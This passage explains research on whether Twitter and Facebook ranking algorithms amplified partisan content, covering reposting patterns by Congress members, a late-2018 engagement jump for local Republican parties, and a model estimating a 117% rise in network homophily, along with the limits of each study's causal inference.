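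This would explain why left-leaning users' algorithmic feeds contained so many more right-leaning posts in 2023. It remains a hypothesis, because the researchers studied what people reposted, not how Twitter ranked posts. From 2016 on, most users saw Congress's posts through a ranked feed, so some of the difference in reposting may be both a cause and a result of ranking.

In the same data, liberals were more likely than conservatives to repost politicians' toxic (rude or disrespectful) messages, so a system that rewards reposts would give rude Democrats an additional boost. This is consistent with the finding that right-leaning accounts posted more agitating content in February 2023, because that finding covers what accounts of all kinds wrote rather than what readers reposted from members of Congress. Partisan habits therefore don't all push a ranking system in the same direction, and their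 combined effect could change with the system's weights.

*Facebook Algorithm Changes May Have Amplified Local Republican Parties*, by Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, found that near the end of 2018, posts by local Republican parties began to draw far more comments, shares and reactions than posts by local Democratic parties. Facebook had announced its new emphasis on comments and reshares in January 2018. The "may" in the title is appropriate because the jump came most of a year later, close to the midterm elections, and interactions alone can't show whether the feed changed or Republican supporters became more active.

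Callum Shaw tried to estimate the platform's part and the users' part separately, using Meta's data on how Americans of different political leanings engaged with news between 2017 and 2019. Shaw estimated the network's homophily, or how closely it keeps news among like-minded people, by measuring how strongly sharing by one political group predicts what other groups then see. The method separately estimates how much users prefer to engage with news that suits their own side. Shaw found that the network's homophily rose by 117% at the time of a Facebook algorithm update.

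An abrupt rise is easier to attribute to software than to a gradual change in people's tastes. But Facebook changed everyone's feed at once, so there was no control group, and separating the platform's part from the users' part depends on the assumptions of Shaw's statistical model. If people also began to share different articles because the new feed rewarded doing so, the model has to attribute that change to either the platform or the users.
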